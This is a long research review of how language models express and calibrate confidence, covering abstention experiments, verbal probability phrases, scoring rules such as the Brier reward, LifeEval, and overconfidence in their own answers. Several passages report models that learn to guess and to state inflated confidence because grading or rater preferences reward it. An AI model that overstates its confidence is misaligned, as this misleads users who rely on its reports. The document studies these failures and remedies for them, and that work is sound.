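The researchers recorded two measures of confidence before giving the models the option to abstain. The first was the token probability of the chosen option. The raw values were too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them with the temperature that minimized expected calibration error (ECE) on other questions. For GPT-4o, that temperature was 4.1, which would turn a probability of 99 percent for one of two options into 75 percent. The second measure was the confidence the model stated in a separate request,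 where it chose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The models then received the same questions with a fifth option to decline to answer. GPT-4o chose it 56.6 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question and 69.1 percent on the questions it answered when it could decline.

Token-based confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o would abstain from answering. At 77 percent confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain, and near that point a ten-point increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty or topic. But confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (a rough counterpart to the share of variance explained), leaving most of the variation unexplained.

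Stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but adding it to token-based confidence improved predictions of correctness in all four models, with p-values below one in a million. Adding token-based confidence to stated confidence also improved predictions. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer explained 58 percent of the variance in token-based confidence and 39 percent in stated confidence. The researchers interpret both measures as partial readings of a richer internal state.

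The causal evidence comes from an intervention on Gemma's activations. Pushing them in a low-confidence direction raised the abstention rate from about 28 percent to 66.5 percent, and pushing them in the opposite direction lowered it to 7.0 percent. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for 67 percent of the effect, and a change in the rule connecting confidence to abstention accounted for 26 percent.

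This evidence is less direct than it sounds. To find the direction, the researchers compared questions on which the best answer was much more probable than the option to abstain with questions on which the two were close, so adding that direction should make the model answer more often almost by construction. Their measure of changed confidence also included the change in the abstention option's probability, and the model abstains when that probability is the highest. The experiment shows that activations of this kind control whether the model answers or abstains, but it doesn't isolate a sense of confidence that comes before that decision. The researchers also didn't manipulate stated confidence, so the evidence for its role is only correlational.

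In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, and token-based confidence from the original round still predicted which questions a model skipped. But the models did not follow the rule exactly. When its token-based confidence was 80 percent, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46 percent. Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80 percent until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the most effective one.

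*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used AUROC to measure how well stated confidence and token-based confidence each predicted abstention and correctness. Stated confidence predicted abstention substantially better than it predicted correctness, while token-based confidence predicted the two about equally well. The paper argues that a signal that tracks correctness should predict abstention only to the extent that it predicts correctness.

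That standard is too strict. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 0.9 confidence in half its answers and 0.6 in the other half, and abstains whenever it states 0.6. Its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because 60 percent of the answers it withholds are right. A model that acts on its confidence will normally show such a gap. The contrast between the two signals is more informative, and suggests that the stated number partly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer in a way that doesn't help predict whether the answer is right.

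### What "unlikely" means to a model

Models often express confidence in words, which a reader has to convert into a rough probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of eleven words and phrases describes. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open ones. The researchers compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

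On average the models put the phrases in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other phrases somewhat higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. People disagree about this word, and some place it near zero while others place it near 50.

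Words with opposite meanings should have values that add up to 100. The models came closer to this than people.

| Pair | Sum of averages, models | Sum of averages, people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible and certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| very unlikely and very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| improbable and probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| unlikely and likely | 95.7 | 85 |

Models rated both positive words and negative words such as "unlikely" too high, though the paper's abstract stresses the negative ones. The extra bias for negative words averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call the difference suggestive. They also asked models to turn a number into a phrase and then, in a new request, the phrase back into a number. Most models were reasonably consistent, but a few did no better than chance.

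The test used phrases on their own, and context can change their meaning. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belém and colleagues, who found that models give the same phrase a higher number when it accompanies a statement the models judge to be true. People do this too, but much less. Agreement about the meaning of "likely" also doesn't show that a model uses the word for answers that are likely to be right.

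### Grading that rewards guessing

Any link between a model's stated confidence and its own accuracy has to come mostly from training after pretraining, but some of that training may weaken the link. Steyvers and Peters suggest that human raters prefer answers that don't express uncertainty, and that models trained on those preferences learn not to express it.

Grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, and any guess with a chance above zero scores better on average than "I don't know". A test scored this way favours models that always guess, and training with the same score teaches them to do so. It also doesn't reward accurate statements of confidence, because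 the stated confidence doesn't affect the score.

One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a mistake costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs three points and the model should answer only if it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right. A rule of this kind rewards a correct decision about whether to answer, but not an exact statement of confidence.

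### A reward for stating the true probability

Damani and colleagues added the Brier score to the reward for a right answer. With z for the outcome (1 or 0) and c for the stated confidence, the reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence c equals the true probability p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability maximizes the average reward. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for 0.9 and 0.40 for 1. The highest possible average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

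Other scoring rules that reward honest probabilities don't all have this second property. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome, an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right, stated at 0.3, would earn −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier reward, the deliberately wrong answer also earns 0, but the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average.

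Damani and colleagues reported that training with this reward substantially improved calibration without lowering accuracy, including on types of questions the training had not covered. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse.

### Why the reward may not be enough

The derivation shows which policy gets the highest reward, but training may not reach that policy. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, which lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. They trace the problem to the confidence values that models state before such training. In three small open models, fewer than 5 percent of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered at a few high numbers even for wrong answers.

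Reinforcement learning, the type of training used here, tries out responses and makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. A confidence value that the model almost never states rarely gets a trial. Wang and colleagues express this as a formula for the push that training gives to each possible value:

push = probability of stating the value × (average reward for it − average reward overall)

Suppose a model answers half of the questions of a certain kind correctly. It states a confidence of 0.95 for 99 percent of them and 0.5 for the rest. The value 0.5 is correct and receives a higher reward, but training pushes the model towards it with a strength of only about 0.002. If the model stated the two values equally often, the strength would be 0.05, which is 25 times as large.

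The trained Qwen model's confidence varied too little with the difficulty of the problems. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues teach the model a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning, by training it on examples with prescribed confidence. They let the model answer each question 50 times and set the confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the success rate is 60 percent, right answers get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average confidence is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the success rate. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, and the model learns its reasoning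 only from the right answers. Across 16 benchmarks, this initial training improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

### A preregistered failure and its rescue

Low-confidence examples were also decisive in a study of Gemma 3 4B. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a plan to train the model to state how consistently it answers correctly. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers determined the confidence it was trained to state, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for ten.

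The training set included only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target confidence of 95 percent, and the model learned to state high confidence for nearly everything. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2 to 49.6 percent, and under the registered rules the project had to stop.

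Cacioli then ran an unregistered experiment with all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence targets stayed near chance at 0.501. But after training, the model almost always stated either 95 or 5 percent confidence. It was right on 77.1 percent of the answers it gave at 95 percent and 22.3 percent of those it gave at 5 percent. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training.

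Cacioli describes the method as passing on the model's own consistency, without an outside judge of correctness. However, someone has to compare the ten answers with an answer key to count the correct ones. Agreement among the answers can be measured without a key, but a mistake that the model makes every time would then receive high confidence. The study therefore shows that a small model can learn from graded examples to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and Cacioli says that even this needs replication.

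The trained model also scored 77.4 percent on a general multiple-choice test, up from 54.2 percent. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have added that much knowledge. The format of the answers changed too, and Cacioli had to read them with a different program, so part of the gain may come from formatting.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published guidelines for model behaviour, asks models to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking conflicts with right-or-wrong grading, which scores no answer the same as a wrong one. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks them to have calibrated uncertainty, admit when they don't know something, and convey no more or less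 confidence than they have.

The *Model Spec* also recommends everyday language over percentages unless someone asks for a number. A user may then read "possible" as a 37 percent chance when the model would have put the probability at 51 percent.

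## Whether stated confidence matches the share of correct answers

A figure such as "70 percent" is more precise than "possible", but it helps a user only if it is well calibrated. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested the calibration of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to its main analyses before collecting the data. The models' average confidence was 88 percent, but only 79 percent of their answers were correct.

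Developers market five of the eleven models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The study calls the other six chat models: Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model stated the probability that its answer was correct or, on multiple-choice questions, a probability for every option. The table averages the published results over the eleven models.

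| Question set | Task | Questions | Mean confidence (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | science questions with four options | 995 | 91 | 96 |
| SAT-EN | reading questions from a US college entrance test | 173 | 82 | 94 |
| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92 | 82 |
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles from a US law school entrance test | 86 | 84 | 59 |
| LifeEval | predicting a person's age at death | 751 | 61 | 53 |
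| HaluEval | judging a ready-made answer | 1,790 | 69 | 52 |

The rows differ slightly from the headline figures. Weighted by the number of questions, they give an average confidence of 81 percent and an accuracy of 72 percent. The gap between confidence and accuracy is nine points in both.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists have observed this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It also appears within the logic puzzles, which were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models solved 95 to 97 percent of them, with average confidence between 82 and nearly 100 percent. The other seven solved 29 to 45 percent, but their average confidence was between 64 and 90 percent.

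HaluEval fits the pattern less well. In this benchmark, the model receives a question and an answer, which is false about half the time, and states the probability that the answer is correct. The 52 percent in the table is the share of supplied answers that were true, so it doesn't measure how hard the task was for the models.

Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable response, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also left out 54 responses such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". These were the most open expressions of uncertainty, but there were too few to change the averages much.

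### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

A perfectly calibrated model can show the hard-easy effect, even though the effect looks like a bias. Suppose half of all questions are easy for a model and half are hard, and it answers 90 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones correctly. The model judges whether each question is easy or hard, and is correct 75 percent of the time.

When a question seems easy, the probability is 0.75 that it is easy and 0.25 that it is hard. The best confidence to state is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 80 percent. When a question seems hard, the same calculation gives 60 percent. A model that states these two values is perfectly calibrated.

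If a researcher sorts the questions by their real difficulty, the average confidence on hard questions is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 65 percent, because a quarter of them seemed easy. That is 15 points too high. On the easy questions it is 75 percent, which is 15 points too low. The model could not have avoided these errors with the information it had.

More generally, suppose that average confidence rises by only k points for each point by which accuracy rises, and that the two are equal at an accuracy of m. Then

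overconfidence on a set = (1 − k) × (m − share correct)

In the example, k is 0.25 and m is 70 percent. Any k below 1 produces a hard-easy effect, whether the cause is noise or a model stating nearly the same number every time.

Noise of this kind can't explain the nine-point gap. In the example, the errors on the easy and hard questions cancel out, so average confidence equals average accuracy. Overconfidence on the whole test requires either a real bias or a test with more hard questions than the model's confidence allows for. Michael and colleagues think the difficulty of their questions accounts for part of the gap. They add that anyone with incomplete knowledge will sometimes be wrong for reasons they don't know about, which raises confidence even without noise.

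### A question whose correct confidence is known

Question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while changing little else. A typical question describes an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model must estimate his age at death and state how confident it is that the estimate is within 5 years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the age already reached or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

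The correct confidence comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. If the model guesses age k and the range is r years, it is

p = sum over ages i from k − r to k + r of S(i) × q(i)

S(i) is the share of men alive at 25 who reach age i, and q(i) is the probability that a man who reaches that age dies before his next birthday. Each term is the share of these men who die at age i, so the sum is the share alive at k − r minus the share alive at k + r + 1.

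Suppose the model guesses 78. The shares of survivors below are invented round numbers, but the method is the one in the study.

| Range | Ages at death covered | Alive at the start | Alive after the end | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77 to 79 | 61% | 53% | 8% |
| 5 years | 73 to 83 | 70% | 42% | 28% |
| 20 years | 58 to 98 | 89% | 1% | 88% |

A model that stated 35 percent for the five-year range would be seven points too confident. Nobody has to wait for the man to die or collect hundreds of similar answers to establish this. The correct confidence is itself a base rate, the share of such men who die between 73 and 83, so LifeEval is a rare case in which the two kinds of number discussed from the start ought to be the same. (The tables apply the death rates of 2022 to every age, so they are not a forecast for someone who is 25 now.)

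On the one-year questions, the models stated 34.2 percent confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6 percent. On the 20-year questions, they stated 80.5 percent, while the true probability was 92.0 percent. Their confidence rose by 46 points when it should have risen by 82. Noise in judging difficulty is a weaker explanation here than with trivia, because the prompt states the range. A model with a rough estimate of the distribution of ages at death can infer that a three-year window includes few of them.

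The reasoning models did this far better than the chat models.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability that the guess was within range | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
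| Share of confidence values that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The two groups guessed ages almost equally well, and the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8 percent. Nearly all of the difference between the groups is in their confidence. The fifth row is approximately 1 − k from the formula above. Its value for Claude Haiku 3 was 0.996, which means the model's confidence hardly changed with the question, and that confidence averaged about 80 percent.

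Some of the reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables, which are public. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found clear use of specific table values in 71 percent of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50 percent of those from o3. It found almost none in the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose ECE was still less than half of GPT-4o's (0.040 against 0.085), so memory can't be the whole explanation for the low errors. Recalling a life table is a reasonable way to answer a question about life expectancy, but it makes the result less informative about how these models judge answers they can't look up or calculate.

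The reasoning models' advantage was smaller or absent on the other sets. The average ECE on science questions was 0.064 for reasoning models and 0.067 for chat models, and on true-or-false trivia it was 0.10 and 0.12. Reasoning seems to help most where the correct confidence can be calculated, which may not be possible for trivia. The reasoning models were overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. On the reading questions, o3 was underconfident: it was right 98 percent of the time with an average confidence of 76 percent.

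Michael and colleagues could compare stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, which usually had a slightly lower ECE. The comparison is not entirely fair because the models reasoned before answering, and once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* points out that such differences in method partly explain why studies disagree about how well models can assess their own limits.

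### Answers presented as the model's own

The HaluEval prompt also presented the supplied answer as one the model had given earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96 percent in these answers, about half of which were false. A second study suggests that presenting an answer as the model's own matters a good deal.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's message. They tested six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and then repeated the test on GPT-5.2. On average, confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

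| Measure of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The size of the effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in the larger Qwen model and less than 2 in the larger Llama. Flattery would be expected to have the opposite effect, with models giving higher confidence to the user's answer.

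The researchers asked about all four options of each question. Exactly one option is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100 percent. The average total ranged from about 198 to 315 percent, depending on the measure, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and from about 135 to 243 percent when they were presented as the user's. A total of 200 percent means the model's average confidence in each option is 50 percent, although only 25 percent of the options are right.

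Part of the increase may be reasonable. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of such four-option questions correctly. Each option it rejects is then right 10 percent of the time on average, so the fact that it chose an option is strong evidence for that option. In this experiment the evidence was misleading, because the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, including at least three that it would not have picked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the effect similarly, as trust in whatever process produced the answer.

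But the effect also appeared on questions without options, where researchers don't have to attribute to the model an answer it rejected. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, average confidence was 10 to 20 points higher on school mathematics problems and 8 to 11 points higher on questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration was worse on average in both cases, so the extra confidence was not justified. The researchers recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. This requires no training, but the totals still stayed above 100 percent.

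The study also compared each open model with its pretrained version, using the token probabilities of the four options. Training as a chat model raised expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 13 points on a scale of 100, and the chat format added about 3 more. Most of the increase therefore comes from the training after pretraining, including its rewards, rather than from the chat format.

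### When confidence identifies the model

If a model's confidence hardly varies, a reader can mostly learn from it only which model produced the answer. Lee (2026) reports an example in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, based on tests of fairly recent models in July 2026. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had each written a few sentences by hand about whether they were happy. The models had to match each text to its writer's age and gender and state their confidence in each match. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

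The first two columns below are based on sessions in which the prompt gave no information about where the texts came from. The correlations also include sessions that used three versions of the prompt with added context.

| Model | Correct (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 | −0.14 |
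| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 86 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 | +0.02 |

The most accurate model was among the least confident, and the least accurate was the most confident. Within each model, confidence was a poor guide to which matches were right, and three models were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence had a standard deviation of only 5 points, so it could hardly have tracked correctness. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was close to its share of correct answers, but its confidence in each match had no detectable relation to whether that match was right.

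The study has 3,225 scored responses, but they all concern the same three texts, so a correlation mainly shows whether a model happened to be more confident about the texts it got right. Lee also chose texts that go against expectations for the writers' ages, with the 17-year-old writing formally and the 45-year-old joking about hockey tickets. The signed originals have since been lost, so no one can check the ages. Lee describes the work as a case study and warns against treating its figures as general rates.

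The result doesn't hold for every kind of question. Stated confidence was a good guide to correctness in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. A model can evidently separate right answers from wrong ones in one field but not in another, and a user who sees "88 percent" can't tell which case applies.

### A model's success rate as a base rate

One remedy would be for the model to base its confidence on the share of similar questions it answers correctly, which is a base rate. A model that did this and was right a quarter of the time on such texts would not state 88 percent confidence. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can estimate this rate. People and chatbots answered a set of questions, rated their confidence in each answer and estimated how many they had got right.

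In the first study, 502 people and two chatbots predicted the results of American football games, with a new group of people each week and one attempt per chatbot. In the second, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscar categories with five nominees each, and each chatbot did so 15 times. In the third, 164 people guessed what 20 rough sketches showed, and each chatbot did so 30 times. The third study also asked for an estimate in advance, after five practice sketches with answers.

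| Task | Respondent | Estimate before | Correct | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football games (%) | People | – | 60.6 | 58.7 |
| Football games (%) | ChatGPT-3.5 | – | 66.4 | 67.1 |
| Football games (%) | Bard | – | 56.7 | 65.7 |
| Oscar categories (of 9) | People | – | 3.65 | 4.29 |
| Oscar categories (of 9) | ChatGPT-3.5 | – | 5.20 | 5.83 |
| Oscar categories (of 9) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | – | 6.13 | 6.13 |
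| Sketches (of 20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| Sketches (of 20) | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Sketches (of 20) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

ChatGPT-3.5's football estimates hardly changed from week to week, while its results varied with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, given about 15 games a week and a 66 percent chance of being right on each. A steady estimate near 67 percent is therefore close to the best possible, and its average error of 9.4 points was smaller than the 15.7 points for people. The chatbot may have taken the rate from writing about football forecasts, without using any information about its own accuracy.

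Despite this accurate estimate, ChatGPT's confidence in individual games barely distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. People did no better, at 0.52. With the sketches, Gemini got fewer than one in 20 right and estimated that it had got 14 right, yet its confidence in individual guesses had an AUROC of 0.74. That figure is uncertain because only about 28 of the 600 guesses were correct. Still, estimating an overall success rate and distinguishing right answers from wrong ones seem to be separate abilities.

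The sketch task was also the only one in these three studies that allowed a comparison of estimates made before and after the task. People's average error fell from 2.95 sketches before the task to 2.36 after it, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67 and Gemini's from 9.10 to 13.47. Gemini had presumably failed nearly all of the practice sketches too, so it had evidence of its weakness before making either estimate.

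Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of answering, such as how hard they had to search for a word, and that chatbots lack such cues. Another possible explanation is that models tend to favor answers presented as their own. The conversation contains no answers to the 20 sketches before the task, but afterwards it contains 20 in the model's own messages. The sketch study can't distinguish the two explanations.

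Two further studies covered trivia and questions about university life, and added Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The preprint *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* reports that, over all five studies, chatbots judged their own performance about as accurately as people did, or slightly more so, but often failed to adjust their confidence to past results, especially ChatGPT and Gemini. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's report for the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon, notes that Sonnet tended to be the least overconfident. The researchers collected the data over two years as new versions appeared, but the models in the three studies described here date from 2023 and 2024, and the sketch task depended on image recognition, which was then quite new.

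### Asking before there is an answer

If the presence of an answer inflates a model's confidence, asking for the confidence first may help. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposed doing this with two separate prompts. The model is first given only the questions and states how confident it is that it can answer them, then answers them in response to the second prompt. On two multiple-choice tests, this significantly reduced overconfidence and made confidence vary more with difficulty. The models were Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024.

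A model that states its confidence before answering has no answer to examine, so it can only consider what kind of question it faces and how often it would get such questions right. In effect, it has to estimate a base rate for that class of questions. This should help its average confidence match its share of correct answers, but it could also miss useful information, since a model that works through a problem may discover a contradiction that wasn't visible in the question.

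Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as particular people, such as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a given race, gender or age. Stated confidence changed in line with stereotypes, while accuracy stayed the same. If stated confidence were only an estimate of the model's own success rate, it should have stayed the same too. At least part of it must therefore come from stereotypes about how confident such a person would sound.

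### Single answers and frequencies

Well before language models existed, psychologists found that people can be overconfident about single answers but still estimate accurately how many they got right. In an experiment published in 1991, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 50 general-knowledge questions with two options each. Their average confidence in their answers was 66.7 percent, about 14 points higher than the 52.9 percent they got right. But when asked how many of the 50 they had answered correctly, they were off by only about one question on average.

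The two judgments are inconsistent. The students' confidences in their individual answers add up to about 33 expected correct answers out of 50, but the students estimated about 25. The discrepancy remained in a second experiment, in which the researchers told students that 80 percent of the answers given at 80 percent confidence should be right. Many students explained that they were fully certain of each answer they had marked as 100 percent, but knew that some of those answers would be wrong.

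The researchers proposed that people use different reference classes to answer the two questions. To decide which of two German cities is larger, a student might use a cue such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. The student's confidence reflects how well that cue works across German cities in general. To estimate a score out of 50, the same student thinks of past quizzes. Quiz writers like questions on which the usual cues fail, such as whether New York or Rome is further north. Confidence based on cues is therefore too high for a quiz, while memories of past quizzes lead to a realistic estimate of the score.

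If this explanation is right, the overconfidence should vanish when the questions are not selected for difficulty. To test this, the researchers had the same students compare pairs of cities drawn at random. The students' confidence averaged 70.8 percent, and they got 71.7 percent right. However, they underestimated their scores by about nine questions in every 50, apparently because they still expected a typical quiz. Each kind of judgment is therefore accurate when the questions are typical of the class it draws on, and frequency estimates are not more accurate in general.

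Lee's texts are a selected set in this sense. Formal, hedged prose probably comes from older writers more often than from teenagers, so a model that relied on this cue might do well on texts chosen at random. Its high confidence would then be justified for short texts in general but not for these three. LifeEval, by contrast, varies age, sex and range systematically and does not select for misleading questions, so under the 1991 account it should show no hard-easy effect. The chat models showed a very strong one, so misleading questions do not fully explain their overconfidence on hard questions.

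The studies of Cash and colleagues come close to repeating the 1991 experiment on chatbots, because they collected both confidence ratings for single answers and estimates of the total score. In the three studies described above, however, they used the ratings to measure discrimination and the estimates to measure calibration, and did not compare the two. The estimates show that asking for a frequency does not reliably prevent overconfidence. The Konstanz students were off by about one question in 50 when they estimated their quiz score, while ChatGPT-4 overestimated its score on the sketches by between three and four in 20.

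A direct test would be to add up a model's confidence ratings over a block of questions and compare the total with the model's estimate of its score for the block. A chat model has all its earlier ratings in its context and could add them up, so the researcher would have to remove them before asking for the score. In the second Konstanz experiment, the gap on the general-knowledge questions shrank from 19 points to 7 when students estimated their score after every two questions instead of every 50, presumably because they could still remember their ratings. The researcher would also have to present the answers both as the model's own and as someone else's.

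## How models combine a base rate with the facts of a case

The Konstanz students judged single answers and frequencies differently, and this difference also matters when people combine a base rate with evidence about one person, as in medical screening. Suppose that 1 percent of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers but also comes back positive for 9.6 percent of women without cancer. How likely is a woman with a positive test to have cancer?

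If she knew nothing but the base rate, direct inference would give her a probability of 1 percent. Bayes' rule gives the probability once there is further evidence. With H for the hypothesis that she has cancer and E for the positive test,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

Here that is 0.01 × 0.8 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096), or 7.8 percent. Statisticians call the probability before the evidence the prior and the probability after it the posterior. A shorter version of the rule uses odds:

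posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not H), which is 0.8 ÷ 0.096, or 8.3. The positive test raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8.3:99.

Many people answer "about 80 percent", the test's detection rate, overlooking how few of the women have cancer. This mistake, called base rate neglect, is giving the base rate too little weight, or none, once there is evidence about the individual.

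The problem is easier in counts. The table shows what to expect among 1,000 women.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women with a positive test, 8 have cancer, which is again 7.8 percent. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people reason better with such counts, known as natural frequencies, partly because the calculation is simpler. The 8 and the 95 come from the same 1,000 women, so they already contain the base rate, and only one division remains. Counts from separate groups, such as 80 of 100 women with cancer and 96 of 1,000 women without it, leave out the base rate, so they don't have this advantage.

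Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, cites a study in which children aged about 9 to 12 could not combine a base rate with the facts of a case when the numbers were given as probabilities. When the numbers were given as natural frequencies, the children improved with age, and the oldest did as well as adults who were given probabilities. Araya tested whether reasoning models would use natural frequencies to solve a children's puzzle about a hidden card. The card is next to a cat 90 percent of the time. The cat lies 20 percent of the time when the card is next to it and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The cat says that the card is not next to it.

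In 100 such cases, the cat would say this falsely 18 times and truthfully 9 times, so the card is next to the cat in 18 of 27 cases. The models did not use counts unprompted, and used them inconsistently when the prompt asked for them. This doesn't necessarily make them worse at the puzzle, because a model that multiplies correctly has less need for an easier calculation, but it makes their explanations harder for people to check.

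### Reasoning or memory

If a question gives all the numbers, as the screening problem does, a model only has to apply the rule. Without the base rate, the model must first identify that it needs one and then recall the right figure.

A correct answer to the screening problem is weak evidence that a model can apply the rule. The problem appears with these figures in many books and web pages, so a model could have memorised the answer of 7.8 percent. Changing the figures is a simple check. With a prevalence of 10 percent, the correct answer becomes 48 percent, and a model that still answered 7.8 percent would be relying on memory. (LifeEval raised a similar doubt, because some models had probably memorised its life tables.) A stricter test uses problems that no book contains.

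Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, created such problems with ProteinWorld, a program that generates fictional proteins. Each of its worlds has eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, all with made-up names. The prompt states the prior probability of each class and the chances of every experimental result. The model picks an experiment, sees the result and states a new probability for each class, up to six times. The prompt gives enough information to calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule and compare them with the model's.

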